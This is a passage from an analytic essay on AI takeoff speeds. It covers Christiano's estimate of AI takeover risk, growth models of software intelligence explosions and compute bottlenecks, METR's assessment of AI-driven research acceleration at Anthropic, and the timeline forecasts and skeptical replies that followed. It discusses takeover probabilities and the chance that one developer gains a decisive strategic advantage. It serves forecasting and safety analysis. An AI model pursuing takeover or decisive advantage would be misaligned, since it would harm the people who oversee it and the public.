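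A week later Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months". He put the risk of takeover in the next year at closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also thought there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the present pace. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen.

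Christiano's main reason is that AI companies are increasingly automating their own research, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of the labor that goes into the next AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he had been influenced by the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and by the evaluation organization METR's published findings about Anthropic.

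This forecast is consistent with his view that progress is continuous, but it fits badly with his 2018 test. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and world output doubled during 2028, the takeoff would count as slow only if output had already doubled between the end of 2023 and the end of 2027, and it has grown far too slowly for that. The takeoff could still count as slow if superintelligence took many years to affect the economy. Otherwise, Christiano gives a one-in-three chance to an outcome that is a fast takeoff by his own definition.

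So far, Christiano has been more right about the technology than about the economy. Useful but limited AI came first, as he predicted, and nobody went straight from a useless program to a superhuman one. But the years of extremely fast economic growth that he expected before powerful AI have not begun, and Yudkowsky's guess that output would look almost normal until late in AI's development has been more accurate. The sudden phase change that Yudkowsky expected has not happened either.

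AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics had underestimated AI the most. AI researchers had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. These results make Christiano's short timescale harder to dismiss, but they don't show whether AI research will keep accelerating once AI does all of it, which depends partly on how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

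Others who follow AI closely give different odds. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that AI able to take over AI research completely is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome when it is only a real possibility.

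People disagree partly because they count different things as the end of a takeoff. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who are not very worried expect human-level AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. She suggests asking how many years of progress, at the old human pace, would happen in one calendar year if AI did all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries and robotics. One person could answer two and another a hundred even if they agree completely about how good next year's AI will be.

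Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve of them. Constantin reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic and could have taken most of the companies' work on algorithms. Hanson had welcomed such leaks because they stop one competitor from dominating the rest. Christiano worries that they also stop a leader from slowing down. If a company paused because its AI was becoming dangerous, a rival could steal the AI or the methods behind it and carry on.

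## Growth models of AI that improves its own software

If AI takes over AI research, better AI will supply more research labor, but each further improvement will also take more labor to find. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, tries to estimate which effect is stronger. It assumes that the number of chips stays fixed and examines how far AI could get by improving only its software, which covers algorithms, training data and methods of getting more out of a finished model. Software progress needs no new factories, so this feedback loop could run much faster than one that has to wait for hardware.

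### The growth equation

Forethought starts with a toy example in which one AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers make AI twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish them in 1.5 months. The doubling after that takes 4.5 papers, and four researchers finish those in a little over a month. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and in the example efficiency reaches infinity after eight months.

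If the second doubling requires six papers instead, and the third requires eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling requires less than twice the work of the one before, because the workforce doubles each time.

The general version is an equation for how fast software improves. If *S* is the level of software and *R* is research effort, then

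growth rate of *S* = *c*·*R*^*λ*·*S*^(−*β*)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 1, the same effort brings half as much proportional progress after software has doubled.

While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, *R* grows in proportion to *S*, and the growth rate of *S* becomes proportional to *S*^(*λ*−*β*). Progress accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1. This ratio, the returns to software research, is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so researchers can estimate it from past data.

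If *β* = 1 and the first doubling takes a month, a *λ* of 1.2 makes each doubling take about 0.87 times as long as the last, and the curve reaches infinity in under eight months. With a *λ* of 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, but software still doubles seven times in the first year, becoming 128 times as good. An *r* below 1 therefore rules out an explosion, but software can still improve very quickly for a year.

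In the earlier equation for a head start, the exponent *p* equals 1 + *λ* − *β*, so a leader's relative advantage grows only if *r* is above 1.

### Forethought's estimate of r

The best data come from image recognition, where the research group Epoch AI compared growth in training efficiency with growth in the number of researchers and estimated *r* at about 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). Similar analyses gave 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

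Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from the figure for image recognition and adjusts it for a future in which AI does the research with a fixed supply of chips.

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models, which are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
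| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains after training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick the easy ideas at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Forethought gives 1.2 as its median, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%.

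Each adjustment involves a lot of guesswork, and a small change in one of them can move the answer across the threshold. To account for the gain from more capable models, Forethought multiplied its estimate by 2. Small machine learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. If Forethought had changed only this factor, to 1.7, the median would have been almost exactly 1.

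### A large jump and a mild acceleration

Research would also speed up as soon as AI took it over, whatever the value of *r*. Forethought considers a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. In a simple model, this 900-fold increase in labor makes progress about 15 times as fast, with the extra researchers contributing a factor of 2.8 and the faster thinking a factor of 5.5. Faster thinking helps more because it causes less duplication of work.

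In a survey, five AI researchers gave estimates that imply software progress would speed up about 10 times when they judged the total directly, and 28 times when they judged each source of improvement separately. Forethought cautiously chose a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, because weaker AI may already have found many of the easy improvements by then.

On the median figures, this jump matters more than the acceleration that follows. The ratio of *λ* to *β* determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them. Forethought's median values, after allowing for the need for experiments, are 0.3 for *λ* and 0.25 for *β*. Their ratio is 1.2, as in the worked example, but each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, compared with 87% in the example. After ten doublings, the next one still takes about 70% as long as the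 first.

Forethought also assumes that *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches the best that fixed hardware allows. On the median figures, *r* drops below 1 a sixth of the way to that limit, and progress then starts to slow.

After running the model with many combinations of values, Forethought put the chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%. These figures refer to years of overall progress at the recent pace. About half of that progress came from compute, so three years of overall progress would require about six years' worth of software progress. Progress at that rate would be extraordinary, but much slower than the takeoff of days or weeks that Bostrom found plausible.

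### The compute bottleneck

The main objection to these results is that AI researchers need compute for experiments. A million new researchers who share the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for their experiments to finish.

Economists can describe this with a *CES production function*, which states how far one input can replace another. CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution. Here the inputs are compute *K* and research labor *L*, and the output *Y* is the speed of software progress:

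*Y* = [*αK*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

The weight *α* gives the importance of compute, and *ρ* measures how easily labor can replace it. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, the initial speed is also 1. When *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks toward zero as labor increases, and the speed approaches (½)^(1/*ρ*). With *ρ* = −0.2 this limit is 2⁵, so even unlimited labor makes progress at most 32 times as fast. The ceiling is about 6 times if *ρ* is −0.4 and 2 times if it is −1. If *ρ* is 0, there is no ceiling.

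Once research speed is close to its ceiling, more AI labor adds almost nothing, and progress slows because ideas still get harder to find. The returns to extra labor diminish well before then. With *ρ* = −0.2, 900 times as much labor makes research about 10 times as fast, and a million times as much makes it only about 24 times as fast.

Epoch researchers raised this objection using a *ρ* of −0.4 from American manufacturing. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck in AI research. Studies of *ρ* often cover only about twofold variation in the ratio of labor to capital, while automated research would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. AI companies can also test ideas on small models first, an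 option a washing machine factory doesn't really have.

Davidson's best argument is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so both inputs to research grow. A skeptic can answer that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest models, which keep growing. Davidson replies that over the past decade the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, which reduced the world's capacity for such experiments, yet algorithms kept improving.

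This is good evidence that near-frontier experiments are not the only route to progress. But the total supply of compute grew enormously in that decade, so this evidence doesn't show how fast algorithms would improve if the supply stopped growing. Davidson thinks *ρ* probably lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case the bottleneck would have little effect early on. He gives a 10–40% chance that software could raise effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude within a year on fixed hardware.

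### Two answers from the same companies

AI companies' spending should be a better guide than manufacturing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, *σ*, which equals 1/(1 − *ρ*). If *σ* is above 1, labor can replace compute well enough to avoid a ceiling, but if it is below 1, compute limits the speed of improvement.

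Their method compares how much research compute a company uses per employee with the price of labor relative to compute. If employees become twice as expensive relative to compute and the company then uses much more compute per employee, compute and labor are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* at 2.58, which means compute per employee would rise about sixfold if the relative price of labor doubled.

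They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which they measured as its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate fell to −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments.

The answers differ because, relative to wages, compute became much cheaper while a frontier experiment became more expensive. Companies shifted their spending toward compute as its price fell, as they would if it could replace labor. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment at the frontier rose anyway. Measured in frontier experiments, companies spent a growing share of their money on something that was getting more expensive, as they would if labor could not replace it.

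If the second estimate is right, Whitfill and Wu's model gives an explosion only if software progress would also accelerate with a fixed number of human researchers. They find such acceleration fairly implausible.

The second estimate has a serious weakness, though. Whitfill and Wu had only one reported ratio of research to training compute, 1 to 3 at OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. They therefore assumed that the number of frontier experiments never changed, so their data cannot show how companies respond when experiments become more expensive. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The ratio itself is also doubtful, because Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

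### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

Thorstad objects more generally that the growth people predict for AI is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. Evidence that AI progress could accelerate for a while is not enough, because an intelligence explosion requires very fast growth to continue over many orders of magnitude.

Thorstad gives the example of world population, which grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a model published in 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026. Growth then slowed, and current projections show the population leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100. He also points to medicine, where a billion dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s.

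The growth models already represent falling research productivity through *β*, so it does not by itself refute them. Thorstad's point about sustained growth is harder to answer, because in Forethought's own median case *r* falls below 1 early and the acceleration ends. A burst equal to a few years of progress is compatible with much of what Thorstad says, though it could still be dangerous if it starts from AI that already matches human experts.

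He also doubts that better hardware or software brings a proportional increase in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvement.

The choice of scale explains part of this. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds. But the growth models need a measurement of how much more research a better AI model can do, and neither ratings nor transistor counts provide it. Thorstad is right to ask for that measurement, and Forethought's doubling of *r* for more capable models is only a rough substitute.

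### More researchers and better ones

Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that these equations mostly describe AI that becomes cheaper to run. The result is a "labour explosion", in which the number of copies of an AI researcher keeps growing but the copies don't necessarily become more intelligent. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

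But a model that counts copies can also be too optimistic. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If no number of students could do this, more copies of a mediocre AI researcher won't replace a better one either.

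AI might also become better at only some parts of research. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses the chips at 50% efficiency. AI can at most double that efficiency. Progress would then speed up briefly and stall until AI could help with the remaining parts. AI could also become much better at optimizing algorithms without improving as much at other work.

The growth equation also ignores the time a company spends training each new model. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the *generation time*, and proves that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough.

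Growth can still be very fast without that. If each generation takes three months and the gains are twofold, fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold, AI is 1,024 times as capable after a year. A minimum generation time rules out an endless series of ever-shorter generations in the last few days. Forethought suggests that companies could shorten their training runs as software improves, for example by using a 30-fold gain in efficiency to cut a run to a third of its length and make the model's training ten times as large. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could keep shortening the loop until it took almost no time.

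### Innovations that only pay off at scale

Every estimate of *r* also depends on how fast software has been improving, which nobody knows well. In a 2026 review, Epoch AI found estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year by a factor of anywhere from 1.1 to 300, including error bars. Its own best guess is about 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Important earlier estimates of *r* assumed a factor of 3. A tenfold gain is about 3.3 doublings and a threefold gain is about 1.6, so using 10 instead of 3 would by itself roughly double *r*.

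Other evidence points in the opposite direction. Some innovations bring much larger gains in larger training runs. In experiments described by Epoch AI, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, to reach the same performance in small training runs, and 26 times less in runs thirty times as large. If this trend held at the scale of recent large models, the total gain from the LSTM to a modern transformer would be over 20,000 times. Most of that gain would come from just two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

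Researchers had to invent the transformer only once, but its advantage grew as companies built bigger models. An analyst who credits all of that gain to the growing number of researchers will overestimate *r*. AI researchers working with a fixed amount of training compute would have to find innovations that work at that scale.

This argument also rests on limited evidence. The experiments used small models, and the figure of 20,000 comes from extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. Better training data may explain much of the recent progress instead, and AI might be able to improve data without larger training runs. Epoch AI's reviewer still came to think an explosion was less likely, and gave about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. Davidson gives 10–40% for almost the same event, so they disagree more about the models than about how likely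 this outcome is.

Epoch thinks the existing data are too weak to settle the matter and suggests experiments, such as testing individual innovations at larger scales and measuring how much progress researchers make when short of compute. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

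### A calibration from September 2026

AI progress can become self-sustaining before AI replaces every researcher. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to help with research for its progress to accelerate without growth in human labor or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They take *r* to be about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. On that basis, progress accelerates only if each additional point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%.

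They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since companies began to use coding agents, and that the effect is getting stronger. AI is therefore speeding up research, but not yet enough to sustain an acceleration by itself.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed *r*. If software efficiency has improved tenfold each year while research inputs tripled, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the estimate of 9% already exceeds. But research inputs may have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would lower *r* and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used internally to run AI models that write code had grown 100-fold in six months. Outsiders cannot tell how much this changes the result, because the companies have not published what share of their research budgets goes to running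 AI.

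## How much AI sped up research at Anthropic in 2026

The growth models depend on figures that only AI companies have. In 2026 Anthropic let the evaluation organization METR examine some of them. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

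METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The conclusion covers well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether an answer is right, and METR was unsure how far it extends to other work.

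### How METR measured the pace

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. To build such an index, researchers estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values so that the gap between them best predicts the model's score. They can then compare a model from 2024 with one from 2026 even if the two were mostly tested on different benchmarks, provided that results from other models link those benchmarks.

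A METR chart shows Anthropic's AECI rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The chart appears in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026).

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The result also depends on METR's assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. If the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty than the index assumes, recent models have improved more than their scores suggest. Other assumptions give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and most fit the data about equally well.

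When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier figures were too low, they make the acceleration look larger than it was.

Including unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The later internal models also kept improving at the faster rate, which makes a lasting change in pace more likely. The public models alone could be explained by a single jump from one unusually good model, Claude Mythos Preview, with the pace otherwise unchanged. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts that jump into a rise from 12 to 87 hours in the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by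 how long a person would need.

### What caused the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought other non-AI factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

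In interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more ideas with AI. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and one researcher's favored explanation was a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though staff described "signs of life".

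### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose any removals. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, forecasts and details of bottlenecks.

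Outsiders can therefore check only part of the case. They can fit a different line to the AECI chart, but they can't check why METR ruled out compute or how it arrived at 80%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding matters more for an intelligence explosion than the 1.9 figure does, but outsiders can't check it either.

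A company's public summary can also give a different impression from its private one. Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold in its public risk report in August. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below twofold and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one indicator in that version.

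The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at double the fastest pace the company had sustained before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

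METR took no payment for the work, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR depends on such companies for future access. These are reasons for some caution, but METR has criticized Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that the evidence in an earlier risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion, and that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

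### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

If AI doubles the pace of overall progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her estimate starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so the growth rates of compute and efficiency add together.

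Suppose compute and software each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and the total has risen from two units to four. If compute still contributes one, software must now contribute three, so software is improving three times as fast. If software had instead contributed two-thirds of the old total, it would now be improving 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. The calculation assumes that training compute did not start growing faster.

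Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experimental compute are about equally important, so the speed of software progress is proportional to the square root of labor times the square root of compute. If compute for experiments grows no faster than before, doubling the speed takes four times as much labor and tripling it takes nine times as much, which gives her a range of 4 to 9 for the increase in labor.

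Squaring makes the answer very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table repeats the calculation for several values of that estimate, assuming that compute and software previously contributed equally.

| Overall pace compared with before | Software pace | Speedup of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to keep up the new pace. She guesses that after several months of faster progress, the speedup of labor has to be about tenfold, meaning that researchers work as though they had ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. This would help much more than having ten times as many colleagues. She stresses that the true number could be substantially higher or lower.

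A tighter compute bottleneck would make the required speedup even larger. With a *ρ* of −0.4, as in American manufacturing, tripling the pace of software progress would take about 22 times as much labor. With a *ρ* of −1, no amount of labor would be enough. So if extra labor from AI caused most of the doubling, compute has been a weaker bottleneck than many skeptics expected.

Cotra notes that the tenfold figure fits informal Slack polls from October, in which Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

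### Lines of code and staff surveys

Anthropic published its own figures in June, in *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic warned that the code figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, and that the true gain in March was probably somewhat less than fourfold.

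Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much eight times as much code increases research output. In his simplest model, research output is the square root of the amount of code times the square root of everything else a researcher produces, because researchers used to spend about half their time coding. If AI helps only with code, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

The estimate hardly changes with how easily code and other work substitute for each other. If they are harder to substitute, researchers would have moved time away from coding, so they would have had to code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. The time saved would have made them 2.75 times as productive. If code substitutes well for other work, they would have spent nearly all their time coding and needed to be only about four times as fast, which would have made them 3.07 times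 as productive.

The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when allowed to use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, and AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. Researchers may also be writing programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa settles on about 2.5, and says that others at METR disagree with him.

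Self-reports can also be wrong, even about whether AI speeds people up or slows them down. In the same METR trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though unlike Anthropic's staff, they had little experience with AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI is very unlikely to have made every part of employees' work four times as fast. Kwa's 2.5 and Cotra's 10 can both be right only if the speedup quadrupled between the spring and October.

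### Choosing the experiments

In June, Anthropic said that people still had an advantage in *research taste*, the judgment used to choose problems and abandon bad approaches. Claude was already very good at working toward a goal that someone else had set. In one standard test, it had to speed up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

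Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It gave models the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model in November 2025. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had done badly, this shows that models are improving but not that they choose better than researchers in general.

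In a project published in April, Anthropic let a group of Claude agents design every experiment themselves. The agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

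An AI that chooses experiments better gets more out of each chip. Cotra's calculation leaves this out because it treats AI as a source of labor and assumes experimental compute stays on its old trend. If AI made a company's experimental compute twice as productive, tripling the pace of software progress would take 4.5 times as much labor instead of nine times. So METR's doubling does not require researchers to be ten times as fast if AI is also improving their choice of experiments.

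### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario from Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has AI go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Early in 2026, progress seemed slower than the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. In April, after coding agents had improved faster than he expected, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August the group moved its forecast dates only slightly earlier (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

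METR's assessment changed them much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take it to mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They now all expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI and employ the best human researchers in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

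They used several methods:

- If the recent pace continues without any further acceleration, the superhuman AI researcher arrives in July or September 2027.
- Extending the trend in staff reports of their own speedup gives mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's estimates of how much of its research is automated gives late 2027.
- Their full model, which includes the effect of automation on progress, gives February 2027 if AI is now making progress 1.7 times as fast. The date moves later if they also assume that the figure was only 1.2 in May.

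The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all rely heavily on data from Anthropic or on METR's reading of it. When a result had less than a 4% chance under a model, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. One strength of the forecast is that its July and September dates do not depend on compounding. Even if Anthropic only keeps up its present pace, AI could take over most research quite soon.

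### The skeptics' explanations

The blogger nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic may have repeated what OpenAI did a year earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still running in November 2026, he notes that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced *reasoning models*. These models use reinforcement learning to get better at working through problems step by step. Nobody credited coding agents for that change, because the agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, perhaps only because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

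This is a good objection. OpenAI's progress stayed fast after 2024 without much help from AI, so Anthropic's faster pace could also last without it. METR may have had evidence against this explanation, but outsiders cannot see that evidence.

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user fits other lines to METR's chart and finds that a one-time jump with Mythos, followed by growth about 1.6 times as fast as before, fits the data quite well. He thinks the pace has doubled only recently and was closer to 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026. That would make the acceleration so far smaller but still increasing, which is more worrying than a single change to a steady faster pace. He also mentions hiring, noise in the scores, and the possibility that scores tend to follow straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models.

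More data may not settle this quickly, because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude from METR's tests of public models that AI R&D capabilities are getting harder to measure. But the explanations lead to different predictions. If Anthropic's change was like OpenAI's in 2024, AECI should keep rising by about 29 points a year. If AI's contribution is compounding, AECI should soon rise faster, even without faster growth in staff or compute.

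### Which premises this supports

There is strong evidence that AI can improve AI. METR's estimate and Anthropic's own records have different weaknesses, and it would be surprising if AI contributed little to research at a company where it writes more than 80% of the code.

It is much weaker evidence that the improvement accelerates by itself. The change from 15 points a year to 29 is a single increase in speed, and compounding would require earlier increases to cause further ones. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but her figures do not establish that it will. Suppose AI gave researchers almost no help in October 2025 and made them ten times as fast a year later, after a gain of 29 points. Each point would then have raised their speed by about 8%. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at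 about 15% per point if *r* is 1 and about 7% if *r* is 2.1. So even a tenfold speedup could be above or below the threshold, assuming that a point on Anthropic's index is about the same size as one on Epoch's.

Unlike a seed AI improving itself, Anthropic still needs people, a great deal of compute and a series of separately trained models to improve its AI. METR found that AI helped people do research much more than it did research on its own.

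The assessment does not support the premise that the gain stays with one project. It covers only one company, and Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions implies that competitors could use what Anthropic has learned, as Hanson would have expected.

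## How long a lead lasts between AI developers

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one developer might keep its gains even if Christiano was right about a gradual takeoff. He assumed for the sake of argument that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, as Christiano expected. He still saw at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive advantage, whether or not it chose to use it.

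### Thirty years ahead of the world

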